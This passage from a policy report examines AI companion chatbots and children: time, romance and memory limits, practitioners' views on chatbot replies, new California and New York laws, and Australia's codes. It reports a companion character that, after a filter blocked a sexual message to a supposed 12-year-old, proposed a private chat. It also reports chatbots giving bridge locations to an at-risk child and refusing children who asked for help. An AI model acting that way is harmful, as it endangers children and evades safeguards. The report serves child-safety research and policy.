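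A time limit works whether or not the child pays attention to it. If most teenagers spend only minutes a day on ChatGPT, a two-hour limit wouldn't affect them but would stop the few who stay on all evening. But a child can get dangerous advice in the first five minutes, and a child who reaches the limit on one service can open another.

### Limits on romance and memory

Limits on what a companion may write have the best test results. In SAFE-Teen, the teen-aware prompt prevented most failures to maintain romantic or sexual boundaries. This gives reason to expect less harm on companion services, but the test covered only general assistants.

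Adding a filter to a character that remains romantic is a weaker limit. Brinsa describes a test, recorded in a filing in Character.AI's bankruptcy, in which a researcher posed as a 12-year-old. After the filter blocked a message in a sexual exchange, the character, supposedly aged 21, suggested moving to a private chat, which did not exist. The filter had removed one message, but the character's description and the earlier conversation still made similar messages likely.

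Limiting a companion's memory should reduce the drift that DelusionEval found in long conversations. It would also delete earlier signs that a child was in danger, unless the provider stored them separately.

### When a refusal fails a child

Many safety tests count a refusal as a success. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 American social workers, therapists, psychologists and other practitioners who work with vulnerable children about whether that is right.

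The researchers wrote messages from imaginary children, based on documented cases of abuse, neglect and online harm. They sent 12 to a website that returns answers from two randomly chosen chatbots, and selected pairs of replies that differed in ways such as length or whether the chatbot refused. Each practitioner considered two or three cases, explained how they would respond to the child, and judged whether each reply would leave the child better off, worse off or about the same.

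The practitioners objected to bare refusals because a child who has finally asked for help and gets none may conclude that asking is pointless. One practitioner said a refusal would confirm what some children have heard all their lives, that they have nobody to lean on. Another said it was irresponsible to leave a child at that moment without any follow-up or connection to someone else.

But the practitioners did not want chatbots to answer everything. In one case, a child mentioned failing a test and asked where to find high bridges, and a chatbot supplied locations. In another, a 14-year-old wanted gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. Suggesting gifts treated the relationship as normal, while a refusal would have left the child in it. They preferred a reply that pointed out the age difference and explained why it was a concern.

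What they wanted was a short, kind reply that asked about the situation before giving advice and led the child to a person who could help. Several details affected whether a child would accept that help:

- A long answer could bury the one step that mattered. One practitioner would have put a trusted adult or school counsellor at the top of the list.
- A child who doesn't think of a relationship as abusive is unlikely to call a hotline for sexual assault.
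- "Talk to your parents" can be dangerous advice if a parent is violent or addicted.
- A chatbot should admit that it doesn't know the whole situation, without sounding as if it is sending the child away.

Some of these wishes conflict. Recommending a nearby clinic requires the child's location, but some practitioners worried that children might reveal too much. Practitioners also disagreed about individual replies. When a chatbot told a child to speak to their mother, one thought this could be very dangerous and another approved.

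The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so newer chatbots may do better. Each case was one message and one reply, and nobody tested whether the preferred replies helped real children. A benchmark that rewards refusals could rank a chatbot as the safest even if it refuses to help every child in trouble, so benchmarks need expert judgement about what a good reply looks like, which this study provides.

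### What the American laws require

JCOTS counted 16 American states with chatbot laws by the end of July 2026 and warned that legislators were using untested solutions. It still recommended legislation, partly because companies' voluntary commitments had done little to reduce harm on social media.

California passed SB 243 in 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the law requires companion services to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. For minors, services must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind users to take breaks and prevent sexually explicit material. Most of these requirements are notices and referrals, the measures with the weakest evidence.

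The later bill, SB 1119, relies much more on product design. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), names it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. New York followed on 28 October with a law set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | California (SB 1119) | New York (S9051B) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Main duties on 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
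| Users of unknown age | The service must determine their age or give everyone the main protections for children | The service may not offer the banned features until it has established that the user is an adult |
| Time | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a linked parent changes this | No limit |
| Memory | Off by default, with exceptions | No use of personal or health information from an earlier session or more than 12 hours old |
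| Relationships | Reasonable measures against simulated romance and encouraging emotional reliance | No claim or hint of a personal relationship with the user |
| Penalties | Up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one; injured children can also sue | Up to $25,000 per violation, in a case brought by the attorney general |

Both laws address the weakness of typed birth dates. New York lets a service accept a user's stated age only if the user claims to be a minor, which an adult has little reason to do falsely. California lets a service use an age signal from the user's device or app store, so errors in that signal will carry over to the chatbot.

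California's law also requires risk assessments and independent audits. The first audits are due by 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. This exemption probably covers most firms whose main product is a companion.

Under the California law as enacted, a service that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can choose between notifying a linked parent and connecting the child directly to a crisis line. It does not have to notify a parent if that could put the child at risk of serious harm. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, described this duty as stricter than it is, reporting that services must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

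SB 1119 removes the parts of SB 243 that apply specifically to minors, but most of the replacements don't start until July 2027. If the removal takes effect in January, as is usual for Californian laws, minors will have fewer protections under these laws for six months.

New York's restrictions are broader and less precise. The law bans flattery, for example, and unprompted questions about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, said it was unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

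That second ban could conflict with what the practitioners wanted. The child who asked about bridges had not mentioned any feelings, so asking whether they were thinking of suicide might count as unprompted, although it may be the most important thing the chatbot could write. The memory rule has a similar problem. New York's text contains no exception for notes such as ChatGPT's safety summaries, whereas California's definition of memory excludes information needed for a child's safety. New York's attorney general can write regulations that may resolve some of these problems.

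Before the law passed, Sepe (2026) argued for a technology trade association in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* that vague definitions would discourage useful AI for young people and that the rules should cover only children under 13. The first point is fair, but limiting the rules to children under 13 would have left out nearly all the teenagers in the cases that led to these laws.

Neither law's main protections have taken effect, so there is no evidence yet of how they affect children. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) notes that the state's penalties could include shutting down a chatbot, which gives companies a strong reason to comply or to exclude minors altogether.

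### Australia's codes and the services that pulled back

Most of Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes came into effect on 9 March 2026. They require eight parts of the online industry to prevent children from accessing pornography, high-impact violence, and material about self-harm, suicide or disordered eating. For companions, this material includes sexually explicit chats. eSafety describes the codes as addressing harmful material, so a companion that never mentions sex or self-harm could comply while making a child dependent on it. App stores had until 9 September to assess their risks and work out their duties, which include age checks for apps rated 18 and over.

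Three of the four companion services that eSafety questioned in October 2025 reduced access in Australia. Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October, two weeks before the formal notices, when eSafety was already in contact with the companies. Chai reported that it had stopped offering free access there by 8 March 2026, the day before the codes took effect. Its app stayed in the app stores, but users had to pay to chat. Character.AI introduced age checks for Australians and, according to eSafety, ended chat for those under 18 in early 2026.

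The timing suggests that regulation influenced Chub AI and Chai. Character.AI had already announced its change worldwide after several lawsuits, so eSafety deserves less credit for that change. A subscription doesn't check age, though it may keep out many children who have no bank card.

Nobody has established where the Australian users went. eSafety's survey implies that about 125,000 children aged 10 to 17 had ever used Character.AI, 25,000 Chai and 10,000 Chub AI, with some overlap. The survey took place while these changes were under way. About 100,000 children had used a marketed companion in the previous four weeks, so many were still using companions after Chub AI had left. Without an earlier survey, we can't tell whether the number had fallen.

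Some may simply have stopped, as some teenagers on Reddit did when Character.AI added restrictions. In *From Phreaking to Sneaking*, none of the children reported moving to another platform because of social media age checks. But a social network is hard to replace because a child's friends are on it, whereas a companion works just as well if none of them use it. Attachment to a particular character may still keep some children from switching.

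Others could have got past the restrictions with a false age or a VPN. Moving to a general assistant would be easiest, since most Australian children have already used one. Whether that makes a child safer depends on the assistant, since failure rates in SAFE-Teen varied widely. Repeating eSafety's survey with the same questions about every product would show which of these moves was most common.

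### Should minors have companions at all?

Common Sense Media has argued for a ban on companions for minors since its first tests. Robb, who presented the group's research, lists the popular companion platforms as "Unacceptable" for anyone under 18. The case is precautionary. Companions have produced sexual role-play and encouraged self-harm in accounts that stated a teenager's age, while lasting benefits remain unproven. Parents can't see most of the conversations, and several promised safeguards failed in tests. Fowler would extend the restriction to ChatGPT until OpenAI fixes its version for teenagers.

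In 2025, California's legislature passed something close to a ban on AI companions for minors. *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would have barred companies from offering children a companion foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it could in effect ban the technology for minors. He had reason to think so, because no provider can guarantee that a language model will never produce a harmful reply. SB 1119 instead calls for reasonable measures to prevent such replies.

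A ban would also remove harmless uses. In The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026), researchers argue that Character.AI's restrictions ended creative and playful experiments along with the risky conversations. Namvarpour and colleagues studied posts by young people, some of whom made a similar complaint. A child with no one else to talk to might lose the only support they use.

Deciding which chatbots to ban is harder. JCOTS sees no useful policy distinction between marketed companions and other chatbots that people use for companionship. Banning only marketed companions would miss most of the children who confide in a chatbot. If the ban covered every chatbot children could confide in, most teenagers would also lose the chatbots they use for homework help.

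The evidence supports banning particular features for minors more strongly than it supports banning companions altogether. Romantic role-play is the clearest feature to ban, because it accounts for much of the documented harm, providers can greatly reduce it, and children lose little without it. There is also a good case, though with less evidence, for restricting characters written by strangers and memory that carries a relationship from one chat to the next. A company that can't enforce these limits should not admit minors, which would amount to a ban for some smaller services.

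A service that removes a companion has to deal with the children who already depend on it. Character.AI gave its users less than four weeks' notice, and some of the posts about age limits asked for time to adjust. A longer transition would let children save conversations and find other help, but it would also prolong access to a product the company had decided was unsuitable. Researchers could have followed teenagers through the change to learn whether a gradual end was easier on them than a sudden one.
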